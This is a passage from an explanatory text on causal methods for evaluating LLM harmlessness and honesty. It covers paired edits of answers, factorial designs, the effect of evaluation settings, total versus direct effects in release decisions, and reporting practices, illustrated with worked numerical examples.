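*FACT-E* (2026) applies a paired design to models' step-by-step reasoning. It adds errors to the reasoning and measures how much more confident a judge is in the original than in the altered version. This should largely cancel a judge's preference for its own writing, which affects both versions. Pairing doesn't cancel a bias that the edit itself triggers, such as a halo effect from correcting a false date.

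### Did the edit change only honesty?

If the editor corrects only the false claim about ibuprofen, the answer warns of an interaction but still recommends the full dose. If the editor also changes the advice, the test measures the combined effect of both edits, as with the original correction.

Preparing all four combinations solves this problem. The average harmlessness scores might be:

| | Original advice | Safer advice |
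|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| True claim | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Correcting the claim adds 0.2 with the original advice and 0.3 with the safer advice. A developer who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would attribute the whole gain of 0.7 to honesty. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) also varies several features of the prompt in combination, and it scores each response for both factual accuracy and deference to the user.

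The developer should check the edited texts before anyone scores them for harmlessness. A pharmacist who doesn't know the purpose of the test can list every difference between the two versions, including changes in meaning that software would miss. Other judges can score the features that should have stayed fixed, such as tone and expressed confidence. The honesty score should rise, and the fixed features should change by less than a margin set in advance, such as 5% for length. Finding no statistically significant change in length isn't enough, because a real change could easily go undetected in a small sample.

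Editing can also leave traces, such as a sentence in a different style. To measure their effect, the editor can take another set of answers, whose claims are true, and make those claims false, showing the false versions only to the judge. Suppose correcting false claims raises harmlessness by 0.04 and falsifying true ones lowers it by 0.08. If honesty has the same effect in both sets and editing always lowers harmlessness by the same amount, then honesty raises it by 0.06 and editing lowers it by 0.02.

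### Settings that change the scores

The test's own settings also affect scores, so they belong in the graph. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%. These choices include the question format, the maximum answer length, and whether the prompt asks the model to think step by step. The same model could score anywhere from near zero to about 90%, and the ranking of models could reverse.

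"Up to" describes the most extreme case. A length limit that cuts off answers before they reach a conclusion could produce a score near zero, but few evaluators would set such a limit. The claim is also about accuracy, so it doesn't show how much settings affect harmlessness scores.

The paper's framework, called "LLM evaluatology", treats the whole evaluation as a causal system and varies several settings together to estimate the effect of each setting and the interactions between them. Suppose the old chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly with a plain prompt and 72% with a step-by-step one, while the new version scores 60% and 80%. Each version is better with one of the prompts, so a test with a single prompt would be misleading about which version is better. The developer should use the prompt that real users will get, or report both results.

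*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with records from systems already in use. If a company sends harder questions to its larger model, that model may appear worse than the smaller one. Giving both models the same questions avoids this.

### Total and direct effects in a release decision

A release decision should normally rest on the total effect, because users experience every consequence of the change. In the earlier linear example, raising honesty by one standard deviation directly increases harmlessness by 0.40, but it also makes answers more useful to people who intend harm, which lowers harmlessness by 0.15. The total effect is therefore 0.25. Suppose the new version raises honesty by one standard deviation and changes nothing else directly, and the developer requires harmlessness to rise by at least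 0.30 before release. The new version fails this requirement, but would seem to pass if the developer reported only the direct effect of 0.40.

The direct effect is more useful for deciding what to do next. It shows that harmlessness would rise by 0.40 if the developer could keep dangerous answers from becoming more useful, perhaps by removing details that help only an attacker. If such a safeguard had no side effects, the new version would meet the threshold.

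Estimating direct effects also requires stronger assumptions than estimating total effects. A paired edit sets honesty but lets usefulness change as a result. Holding usefulness fixed in the analysis can bias the estimate if an unrecorded factor, such as the number of warnings, affects both usefulness and harmlessness. The developer could avoid this by editing usefulness as well, or could report only the total effect.

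Even a total effect depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the new version raises harmlessness by 0.02 on routine questions and by 0.14 on risky ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average gain of 0.08. If only 10% of real questions are risky, the expected gain after release is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.03.

The developer can't decide whether to release a new version from edited answers alone, because it may differ from the old one in many ways. The developer should also ask both versions the same questions and compare how harmless their answers are. The editing experiment then helps explain how much of the difference comes from honesty.

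### Rival graphs and what to publish

The experts may still disagree about the graph when the developer has to decide whether to release a new version. The two graphs discussed earlier fitted the same scores but gave different effects of honesty on harmlessness. The effect was +0.25 in the graph with a direct arrow from T to S and no hidden common cause, and −0.15 in the graph with a hidden common cause and no direct arrow. Both are below the release threshold of 0.30, so the developer can hold back the new version without settling the dispute.

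If the rule were only that harmlessness must not fall, the two graphs would lead to opposite decisions. Their predictions differ by 0.40 standard deviations, so a small paired test could distinguish them. If each edit raised honesty by one standard deviation and the paired scores again correlated at 0.6, about 40 pairs would give 80% power to rule out one prediction when the other is true.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. For an evaluation based on a causal graph, the developer should also publish:

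- **Definitions:** the wording of each criterion, the judge's version and prompt, and any criteria left out to avoid double counting.
- **Graph version:** the graph itself, the date on which the experts fixed it, and a digest like the one in *Causal Evidentiary Governance*.
- **Disputed arrows:** each side's reasons, along with any common causes that nobody could measure.
- **Conclusions under rival graphs:** the estimated effect and the resulting decision for each graph that the experts still consider plausible.

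If privacy allows, the developer should also release the individual scores, so that a reader who rejects all of these graphs can repeat the analysis with a different graph.
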